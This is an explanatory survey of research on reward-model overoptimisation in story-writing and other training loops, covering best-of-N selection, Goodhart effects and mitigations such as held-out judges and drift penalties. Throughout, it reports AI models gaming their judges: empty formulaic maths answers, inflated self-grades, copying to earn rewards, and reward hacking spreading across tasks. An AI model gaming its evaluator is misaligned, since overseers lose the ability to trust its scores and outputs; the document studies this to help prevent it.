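Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when selection and retraining repeat many times. In their theory, the model produces K samples, and someone picks one. The chance of picking sample x_k is

P(x_k) = e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K))

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two candidates to K. The next model learns only from the picks, and the cycle starts again.

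Suppose half of a model's lighthouse stories end with a twist and the other half end quietly. Readers see two stories at a time. When they see one of each kind, they pick the twist two times out of three. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of stories that readers picked, the share of twists grows like this:

| Rounds of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with a twist | 50% | 58% | 66% | 86% | 98% |

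Readers choose the quiet ending over the twist in a third of comparisons, but ten rounds of the loop amplify their moderate preference for twists until quiet endings almost vanish.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward must rise by at least a certain amount in each round:

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1) / K) × Var_t[e^r] / e^r*

E is the average over the stories a model writes, Var is the variance, and r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, so a set of stories with more varied rewards improves faster. But repeated selection removes that variance. In the limit, every story has reward r*, and selection can't raise the average further.

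Under the theorem, differences in reward disappear, but some variety can remain. If a hundred different plots tie for the highest reward, they all survive in their original proportions. In theory, a pass-or-fail judge could therefore preserve more variety than one that gives every story a slightly different grade.

The theory also implies that one round of selection can multiply the probability of any text by at most K, so two rounds of picking one story from four can multiply it by at most 16. A story that the starting model has no chance of writing never appears. With very large K, the result after t rounds is the same as RL with a drift penalty of β = 1/t, so each further round weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

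These results depend on strong assumptions: each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly, and the reward has an upper limit and stays the same from round to round. Real training is less exact. A model trained on good endings may start writing endings it would almost never have produced before, or it may learn something irrelevant that the selected endings share. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to selection by people whose preferences differ.

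The loss of variety also depends on training only on selected output. If half the data in every round are stories from the original mix, the share of twists in the example levels off at about 58%. More generally, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if selected stories make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of drafts each winner is picked from. With four drafts, that means less than a quarter. The average reward still ends up higher than at the start.

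Their experiments used simple synthetic data and small images, not text. In one, a classifier rewarded images that looked like aeroplanes, and within ten rounds the model produced almost nothing else. In another, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the image showed. The proportions of the ten kinds of image still grew more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. Mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly equal while the reward rose. A story judge with no instruction about genre could narrow the range of genres in the same way.

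Real data protect the model less when someone manipulates which outputs are chosen for training. In similar experiments with images, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not stop malicious selection from steering the model.

### Variety in trained writers

*DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of models' writing at several stages of training. Each model wrote 16 responses to every WritingBench prompt, and variety was the average distance between the vectors representing the responses' meanings. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses' quality.

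| Stage | Qwen, quality | Qwen, variety | Llama, quality | Llama, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.74 | 15.84 | 3.54 | 11.27 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 6.04 | 10.99 | 4.95 | 12.76 |
| GRPO | 6.32 | 9.07 | 5.25 | 12.01 |
| DPWriter | 6.43 | 10.45 | 5.31 | 12.03 |

With both models, GRPO scored higher than fine-tuning for quality and lower for variety, as theory predicts. But most of Qwen's drop in variety came earlier, when it was fine-tuned to imitate example answers. Some of that drop was probably an improvement, since a base model can seem varied because its output strays off topic. Llama, which could already follow instructions, became more varied during fine-tuning.

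DPWriter tries to reduce the loss in two ways. The model first writes a plan in five parts, from the goal and audience to the presentation. At each part, the program samples 32 continuations of every plan and keeps a set of eight that differ as much as possible. It then combines a quality score q with a measure d of how many word sequences a response shares with none of the others in its group:

r = (1 − λ) × q + λ × q × d

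In the experiments λ was 0.6. If d runs from 0 to 1, a story with a quality of 20 gets a reward of 20 when all its phrasing is unique and only 8 when none of it is. A story with a quality of 12 and entirely unique phrasing gets 12, so it beats the better story with no unique phrasing. Below a quality of 10, the reward is simply q, whatever the value of d. Taken literally, this means that a story with a quality of 9 also beats the one that gets 8, which can't be the purpose of the threshold.

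With Qwen, DPWriter had a variety score of 10.45, recovering about 70% of the difference between fine-tuning and GRPO. The score was 9.19 without the reward for variety and 10.05 without the branching plans, so most of the gain came from the reward. With Llama, DPWriter recovered almost none of the difference on this benchmark.

Only models judged the quality of DPWriter's responses. Qwen's rise from 6.32 to 6.43 on WritingBench is weak evidence of better writing, because Jia and colleagues' gibberish-prone model scored highest on that benchmark. Cao and colleagues also found gains for Qwen on two other benchmarks, again without human readers. The reward for variety counts word sequences, so retelling Morag's letter in new phrases would score well even if the plot stayed the same.

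The same idea can work with preference pairs. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues added a measure of deviation to DPO's training objective to encourage stories that differ in meaning and style.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first continues a base model's training on a varied collection of creative writing, then uses RL to encourage variety while requiring complete stories that follow the prompt. The extra training could make stories told by gulls, for example, more common in the first drafts, so later selection would have more of them to choose from.

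## What strong selection does to an imperfect score

Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with Reddit's votes on 73% of LitBench's test pairs. A judge that accurate helps in choosing between two drafts. But a loop may use it to choose among hundreds, and the more drafts there are, the more the judge's mistakes affect which one wins.

### The best of a thousand drafts

Suppose the true quality of a model's lighthouse drafts follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus an error, which follows a bell curve of its own and is unrelated to the quality. Score and quality are then jointly normal, and the judge's accuracy on random pairs depends only on the correlation ρ between them:

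accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

If a judge's accuracy is 73%, its scores have a correlation of about 0.66 with the drafts' quality. The standard deviation of its errors is then about 1.14 times that of quality, so the errors vary more from draft to draft than quality does.

Let m(N) be the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. The highest-scoring of N drafts has an expected score of m(N) / ρ and an expected true quality of ρ × m(N).

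Now give the judge a flaw. One draft in 1,000 happens to contain something that the judge always ranks first, whatever the rest of the story is like, and these drafts are of average quality. If no draft in the batch hits the flaw, nothing changes. If one does, it wins, so the winner's expected quality becomes

0.999^N × ρ × m(N)

| Drafts | Judge's score for the winner | True quality, no flaw | True quality, with the flaw |
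|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.33 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.80 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 4.91 | 2.14 | 0.79 |

Without the flaw, generating more drafts always improves the true quality of the chosen draft, but by less and less. Going from 10 to 100 drafts adds 0.64, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.48. The judge's score also exceeds the true quality by more as the number of drafts grows, from 1.31 points for the best of 10 to 2.77 for the best of 1,000.

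With the flaw, true quality peaks at about 1.5, at around 130 drafts, and then falls. The chance that a batch contains a flawed draft is 1% for ten drafts, about 4% for the 45 drafts of the lighthouse run, and 63% for 1,000 drafts.

An ordinary test of the judge would almost certainly miss this flaw. Only 0.2% of random pairs include a flawed draft, which would be about five of LitBench's 2,480 test pairs. The judge gets half of those right by luck, so its accuracy would be 72.95% instead of 73%.

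A real loop won't match these numbers exactly. LitBench's pairs had a clear winner, so the correlation among similar drafts by one model is probably lower than 0.66. It could also be higher, because votes are a noisy measure of quality and a judge's scores may match quality better than they match votes. The calculation also treats the drafts as independent, but in an evolutionary loop a winning draft's offspring can inherit its flaw, which may soon appear in far more than one draft in 1,000.

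Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey reward models for reasoning tasks in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. They similarly warn that a reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not predict how well it works in best-of-N or RL.

### Why the type of error matters

Goodhart's law holds that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both of the table's columns for true quality are examples, but quality falls in only one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains the difference with four types of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

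*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of plain luck. A draft with a very high score is usually both good and lucky, so its quality is lower than its score. When quality and error both follow bell curves centred on 0, the expected quality of a draft with score s is

E(quality | s) = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

In the worked example the fraction is 0.44, so each extra point of score brings 0.44 points of quality. This fraction is disappointing but never negative, so if luck were the only problem, selecting harder could waste effort but could not make the loop's stories worse.

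*Extremal* Goodhart can make them worse, because a judge may follow a rule that works for ordinary drafts but fails for unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length when it no longer helps. The flaw in the table is an extreme case. QDAIF's judge had a milder version: its scores tracked human ratings in general, but not among the texts it scored highest.

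In *causal* Goodhart, the judge rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. If skilled writers on Reddit like twists, a judge may learn to reward twists, but adding one to a dull story won't make it good. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the writing model deliberately manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the models they tested in 2022, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models could do it.

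Judges don't need a specific flaw for selection to fail. It is enough for very large errors to be slightly too common, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove. They call an error *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve e^(−tx). When a score is the sum of quality and a heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score is most likely the result of one huge error. As the bar for acceptance, t, rises, the average quality of the drafts that clear it goes back to where it started:

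E(quality | quality + error > t) → E(quality)

The proof assumes that the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. If the errors are independent but their tails are light enough, stronger selection raises quality as far as the drafts allow, though in the bell-curve case the rise is so slow that a writer might mistake it for a plateau. With a heavy tail, the story selected from a million drafts is no better than a typical first attempt, and it is worse than that if the scoring errors tend to favor bad writing.

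Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but they think that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 also has a limit on how large its errors can be. It can still give a 10 to every draft that triggers a flaw in its grading, and a loop that keeps only tens would keep all of those drafts.

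*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the importance of a scoring error depends on how it relates to what selection favours. In one case it cites, a prompt mutation raised a model's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task. A story loop that evolves its prompts could similarly raise its scores by using words that its judge rates highly, without improving the stories.

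*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-N and a related method, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the theorem's conditions hold and readers confirm that quality rose and is now falling, the writer has no reason to expect that selecting from more drafts will raise it again.

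### The curves that researchers have measured

Gao and colleagues needed more judgments than people could supply, so they replaced human readers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels to serve as the imperfect judges. Finally, they selected responses with each small model and checked the winners with the gold model.

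To put best-of-N and RL on one scale, they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new way of writing has moved from the original model. It is the average of log(π / π₀) over the texts that the new method produces, where π and π₀ are the new and old probabilities of a text. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.4 for ten drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

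best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues link α mainly to regressional Goodhart, since luck makes the true score climb more slowly than the judge's score. They link β, which bends the curve down, mainly to extremal Goodhart.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values). For best-of-N, the gain is 0.83 with ten drafts, peaks at 1.00 with about 148, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, lower than with ten. The RL curve bends more gently because log d grows more slowly than d.

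The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for 60,000 drafts well. Larger judges had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A writer with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

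RL moved much further from the original model than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the same KL limit can't work for both. The two methods looked more alike when measured by the judge's score instead of KL, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak.

These experiments used general instructions, not stories, and the gold model was an imperfect substitute for readers. The curves show how a small judge's scores diverge from a larger one's. They leave out errors that both judges share, so the decline could start earlier with real readers.

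Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the standard and found that the RL curve also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-N also rose and then fell as N grew.

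According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-N is an optimal way to raise the win rate if N is well chosen, though it remains open to reward hacking. Choosing N well is hard for fiction because only readers can tell at which N story quality peaks.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the task as choosing among random draws from a bell curve with the help of M comparisons, much as in the worked example, and prove that

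gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the share of possible responses that would suit a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 100 drafts, K is 3.6, which limits the gain to 2.69σ, and a perfect judge would gain 2.51σ. Beyond some number of drafts, the data set the limit instead, and extra selection can't add anything the judge never learned.

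That limit rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%. The formula also implies that a writer who collects more preferences can select somewhat more strongly, but that generating more drafts without collecting more preferences risks over-optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a larger reward model, and had them choose among up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward grew roughly as √log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The requests covered many topics, including code and maths, and no people judged the responses.

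### A story writer that improved and then declined

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tried a similar set-up on fiction. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels on further pairs to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used the smaller judges to train story-writing models with online DPO, in which the writing model produces new pairs at every step instead of learning from a fixed collection. The judge therefore keeps scoring stories that differ from those it was trained on.

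Every ten steps, the reference judge compared the writer's stories with those from other stages and runs, which gave each stage an Elo rating. In one run, the writer and the judge that trained it each had 4 billion parameters, and the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The writer's rating climbed to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the reference judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. By the end, a writer trained by the original version of the training judge, which had not practiced on story pairs, was rated higher, at 542.

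More accurate judges often trained worse writers. At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the reference labels more often than judges that only answered "A" or "B", but the answer-only judge trained the writer with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Similarly, Jia and colleagues' more accurate reward model trained a writer that padded its answers.

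The advantage of answer-only judges may not be real, though. The reference judge is also answer-only, and all the models belong to one family, so the answer-only judges may share more of the reference judge's errors. A different judge compared the best stories for 80 prompts and showed no clear preference, choosing the writer trained by the answer-only judge 42 times. The two types of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

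Results depended on the size of both the writer and the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter writer, results kept improving as the answer-only judge grew to 14 billion parameters. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter writer at around step 320. This may be because stronger writers exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the ratings alone aren't enough to confirm it.

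Moving further from the original model sometimes helped. In runs with an answer-only judge, lowering β, the strength of DPO's penalty on drift, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's peak rating from 357 to 1,122. The reference judge's rating rose along with the training judge's, at least over the range tested.

But highly rated stories were not necessarily varied. In one of the answer-only runs, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. No people read the stories, so it is unknown whether human ratings would have peaked at the same point, or at all.

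### Rising grades for revised essays

Grades can also inflate when the loop keeps revising a single draft. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays people wrote for college applications. One model played both author and judge. The judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall grade, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

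Three annotators, drawn from a pool of 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities, then graded each version using the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's grades started close to the human grades and rose well above them. In the last round, the human grades fell while the judge's stayed high.

The two sets of grades agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. A story loop depends mostly on qualities like depth, detail and style, where the improvement people saw either stopped after one revision or partly reversed.

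The same model, GPT-3.5, gave grades much closer to the human annotators' when it read each essay without the earlier conversation. So it could grade these essays reasonably well, and something about the history inflated its grades. The inflation was also clear when author and judge both saw one previous round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's grades and the annotators' was not statistically significant.

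Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. That fits the results, though it isn't obvious why a mismatch in the number of rounds should help so much. With 23 essays, some of the pattern could also be chance. If they are right, Self-Refine's design is risky because it keeps every earlier draft and comment in the prompt.

GPT-4's grades were also too high, but by less, and the human grades for its essays were rising again by the end. Stronger models may therefore inflate their grades less. Both models are old, though, and the GPT-4 result may not hold for longer runs, since five revisions of one essay optimize against a judge far less than thousands of steps of RL do.

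### Which flaw a model finds first

Two 2026 experiments show in more detail how a model comes to exploit a judge. They used maths problems rather than fiction, and because these have correct answers, the researchers could tell exactly when the judge was wrong.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. They studied 14 patterns of empty or formulaic answer that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept as correct. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two by the number of answers per training step gives the pattern's *exposure*:

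exposure = answers per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. RL can reward only what the model writes, so it rewards the first pattern much more often, even though the judge is worse at spotting the second.

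The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, in 36 runs with seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, they chose two patterns so that exposure predicted one and a single factor, either frequency or acceptance, predicted the other. Exposure was right all six times. In the other four, they blocked one pattern by a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three. Blocking a pattern that had previously won delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which another pattern took over.

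The prediction applies only to the start of a run. Once one pattern fills most of the answers, another pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as happened in several runs.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass. In a group of eight, the advantage is about 2.5 if only one answer passes and about 0.7 each if five pass. Story requests that the model handles badly might be risky for the same reason, since a single draft that exploits the judge would score well above the others.

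The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers had to plant the patterns. Without planting, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three control runs showed no exploitation. The team therefore mixed the patterns into the model's training examples beforehand. They made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with two patterns. The results show which flaw a model ends up exploiting when it can already exploit several, but not how often it would find one unaided.

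In fiction, a model already produces many of the things that a judge overrates, without anyone planting them. Suppose that a fifth of its stories rely on ornate similes and the judge wrongly favours 30% of these. With 256 stories per step, the exposure is about 15. The judge might favour a string of pseudo-literary nonsense like Heilig's every time, but if the model writes one only once in 10,000 stories, the exposure is 0.03. If the rule holds for stories, the first sign of trouble will be an increase in a habit the model already has, and the nonsense will come later or never.

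### Judge accuracy and the depth of exploitation

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked how far exploitation goes once it starts. Wang trained two small models to solve school maths problems, in 12 pairings of model and judge, with the judge's opinion as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, which is closer to a story judge's position.

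The table shows the seven pairings for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters). Accuracy is the chance that the judge scores a correct solution higher than an incorrect one.

| Judge | Accuracy at the start | Wrong solutions accepted, start | Wrong solutions accepted, late in training | Problems solved, start | Problems solved, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
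| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

Every judge accepted many more wrong solutions as training went on, and none made the model noticeably better at maths. With the weakest judges, the model nearly stopped solving problems. More accurate judges tended to be exploited less. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between a judge's initial accuracy and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also exploited less, but size alone was a poor predictor, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

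When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead of using a judge, the larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 5.4 percentage points more problems. The smaller one still made no clear gain, so the judge was not always the cause of the lack of progress. But it still solved 32% of the problems at step 150 with that reward, so the collapses to 9% and 2% do appear to come from the judges.

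Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were fluent and laid out in clear steps, with an ordinary mistake somewhere in the set-up or the arithmetic. A story could likewise have polished paragraphs and a plot that doesn't hold together, and no filter for nonsense would catch it.

It is still unclear what determines how quickly a model exploits its judge. One theory is that the speed depends on the gap in ability between the two, so a judge much stronger than the model should take longer to exploit. Two comparisons planned in advance found the opposite, with exploitation coming sooner in the pairing with the larger gap. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own accuracy, and only one judge was smaller than the model it scored.

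Wang's result seems to conflict with Raychev and colleagues' finding that more accurate judges often trained worse writers. One difference is that Wang used ordinary models with a prompt, while Raychev and colleagues compared specially trained judges. Lyu and colleagues also found an exception among trained judges. A judge fine-tuned to check maths answers was more accurate than its base model, at 98% against 93%, but it was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the base model was exploited in only one. Special training can apparently raise accuracy on familiar texts while introducing new flaws. Accuracy is a reasonable first guide for choosing an untrained judge, but a trained judge's accuracy also needs to be checked on the texts the loop produces.

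### Whether the habit spreads

Overwritten stories are harmless in themselves, but training on them would be more serious if a model that learned to game a writing score became more willing to cheat at other tasks.

There is some evidence that reward gaming can spread from one task to others. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* describes experiments with *expert iteration*, which repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring outputs, as a story loop can. When the rewards were flawed, the trained model became significantly more likely to game rewards on sets of tasks it had not trained on, even though it had seen no examples of cheating from anyone else.

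*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* examined whether the seriousness of the task matters. It used 8,993 model-written tasks with different levels of harm and trained a model to game the low-stakes ones. As the title suggests, the behaviour carried over. Human reviewers found that 88% of the tasks designed to allow gaming worked as intended.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguished gaming a coding test from declining to game it. Adjusting the activity along those patterns also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language. The two kinds of gaming seem to have something in common inside the model, which would make it easier for one to encourage the other. Meek and colleagues also warn that undetected reward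 hacking may lead to broader misbehaviour, but they did not test this.

How much of this applies to fiction depends on what information the writing model has about its judge. In the experiment with 8,993 tasks, each prompt explained how the reward would be calculated, so the model had enough information to identify its behavior as exploiting a rule. A model rewarded for ornate similes without any information about the judge may learn only to write ornate similes. The risk is probably greater when the loop gives the model the rubric and the judge's comments, because the model can then learn to aim for the grade itself.

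## Limiting exploitation of the judge

A safeguard can limit how strongly the loop selects on its judge's score, or it can add information the judge lacks. Limits are easy to add, but they can't make the judge better at recognising a good story.

### Stopping before the stories get worse

A *held-out judge* scores the stories but has no influence on which ones survive or what the writing model learns. If scores from the loop's own judge rise steadily while the held-out judge's scores level off or fall, the loop has probably started to exploit its judge. StorySpark did a one-off check of this kind by rescoring its premises with GPT-5.2.

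*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran such a check throughout training, on medical and science questions. The training judge and a separate panel of models marked the same answers against a rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Early in the medical run, 39% of the judge's new decisions to credit a rubric point were wrong, and the share later reached 65%. On an outside medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Anyone who waited for the panel's scores to fall before stopping training could have stopped too late. With a stronger training judge, the benchmark score was still rising when training ended.

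Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested early stopping on 1,000-word stories. Qwen3-8B was both the writer and the judge, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. Training directly on Opus's grades of around 100,000 stories raised those grades by 39 points out of 100. Training on Qwen's grades, and stopping when Opus's grades began to fall, raised Opus's grades by about 3 points, or 8% of that gain. Early stopping kept Opus's grades from falling further, but it couldn't add improvements that Qwen failed to recognise as a judge.

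The turning point also varied considerably between runs with identical data, so a writer can't reuse the stopping step from an earlier run. Ye and Benton found the decline hard to reverse, so it is worth saving a copy of the model at every check, or the best story of each generation in a search loop, and going back to the last good one.

A held-out judge gradually loses its independence if the writer consults it often. Using its scores to choose the best of fifty saved models is best-of-N selection with N = 50, so the winner will partly reflect the judge's errors.

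### Penalising drift

The usual limit in RL is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the judge's score for story y in response to request x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since the KL divergence is an average of log(π / π₀), each story in effect earns its grade minus β times the increase in its log-probability. Suppose β = 0.1. A story with a grade of 8 whose log-probability has risen by 20 earns 6, while one with a grade of 7 whose log-probability has risen by 5 earns 6.5.

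The penalty limits good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose that one story in 1,000 has a flaw for which the judge wrongly adds 2 points, and that the stories otherwise score the same. By the formula behind DPO, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), the flawed share becomes 0.7% at β = 1, 5% at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 0.2. An equally rare kind of story that deserved its 2 extra points would spread at the same rate. No value of β therefore blocks the flaw while letting the improvement through.

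*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that a drift penalty can stop one exploit without stopping others. It trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward for the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. The easiest way to earn this reward is to copy. Under GRPO, the copied share of the answers rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and their length fell from 74 words to 14. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers grew shorter and emptier, which are also ways to avoid unsupported sentences.

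Setting the penalty too high can also hurt a story writer's results. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the writers with the weakest penalty reached the highest peak, at least by the reference judge's scores.

### Several judges

A loop can average the scores of several judges or let them vote, as in one of the systems that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe. This helps only as far as their errors differ. If m judges are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of c, the panel is worth

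m / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent judges. With c = 0.8, five judges are worth 1.19 and a thousand are worth 1.25.

Judges share errors partly because companies train their models on much of the same public text. If reviewers in that text praise dense imagery, every judge can learn to treat it as a sign of quality. Some judges also learn from other models. LitBench's reasoning judges were trained on explanations by GPT-4.1, so they could have picked up its mistakes. A panel that included both them and GPT-4.1 would therefore give less independent opinion than its number of judges suggests.

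*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, partly because the members shared errors. It also reports that when judges shared a mistaken doubt about a whole kind of answer, the trained model learned to refuse such questions even when it could answer them correctly. Using a jury of judges did not prevent this. A panel that undervalued quiet endings could similarly train a model to avoid them.

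Scores for different criteria can overlap as much as scores from different judges. In *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026), a small team trained a model to write programs that draw watercolours. The reward combined nine signals, including scores for recognisability, aesthetics, technique, depth and following the prompt. Training stalled, and every picture was a flat flower with five rounded petals. The team had expected those five scores to measure different things, but they had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with one another, so using all five added little to using one. Some of that correlation must reflect real quality, because a good picture should do well on several criteria.

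Narreddi replaced these scores with a judge's comparisons between each new picture and two from a collection that Narreddi had rated by hand. The reward depended on how many of the two the new picture beat. The next run reached the old reward level three times faster, and its reward kept rising. The two rewards measure different things, so these results don't prove that the pictures were better. The hand-rated pictures bring one person's taste into the reward, which comparing drafts from the same batch, as Writing-Zero does, would not.

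Those references were pictures a model had made and a person had picked. For stories, a writer could use published fiction instead. This works only if the judge can recognise the published passage as better, and Meta's researchers found that their judge often could not.

### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Meta's Jason Weston announced on 29 September 2026, "we've solved the AI slop problem". "Slop" commonly means poor, mass-produced AI writing. Meta published its full account in October as part of *Aligning Autoresearch*.

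The team removed one section from a published computer science paper, such as its introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Judges compared the replacement with the original, seeing the two in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Depending on the pairing, the judge preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5.6 supplied the instructions for writing a rubric for each paper, the model's section scored higher every time.

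The rubrics were long lists of the claims, methods and results that a section should cover. A model can score well by cramming the whole paper into its introduction, while a good author loses points for deliberately leaving things out.

To rebuild the rubrics, the team revised the *meta-prompt*, the instructions from which a model writes a rubric for each new paper. The procedure repeated these steps:

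1. A model writes a rubric for each paper, without seeing the missing section.
2. A judge uses it to score the author's section and a model's version.
3. A second model sees the average gap between the two scores and the cases where the author lost, and revises the meta-prompt to widen the gap.

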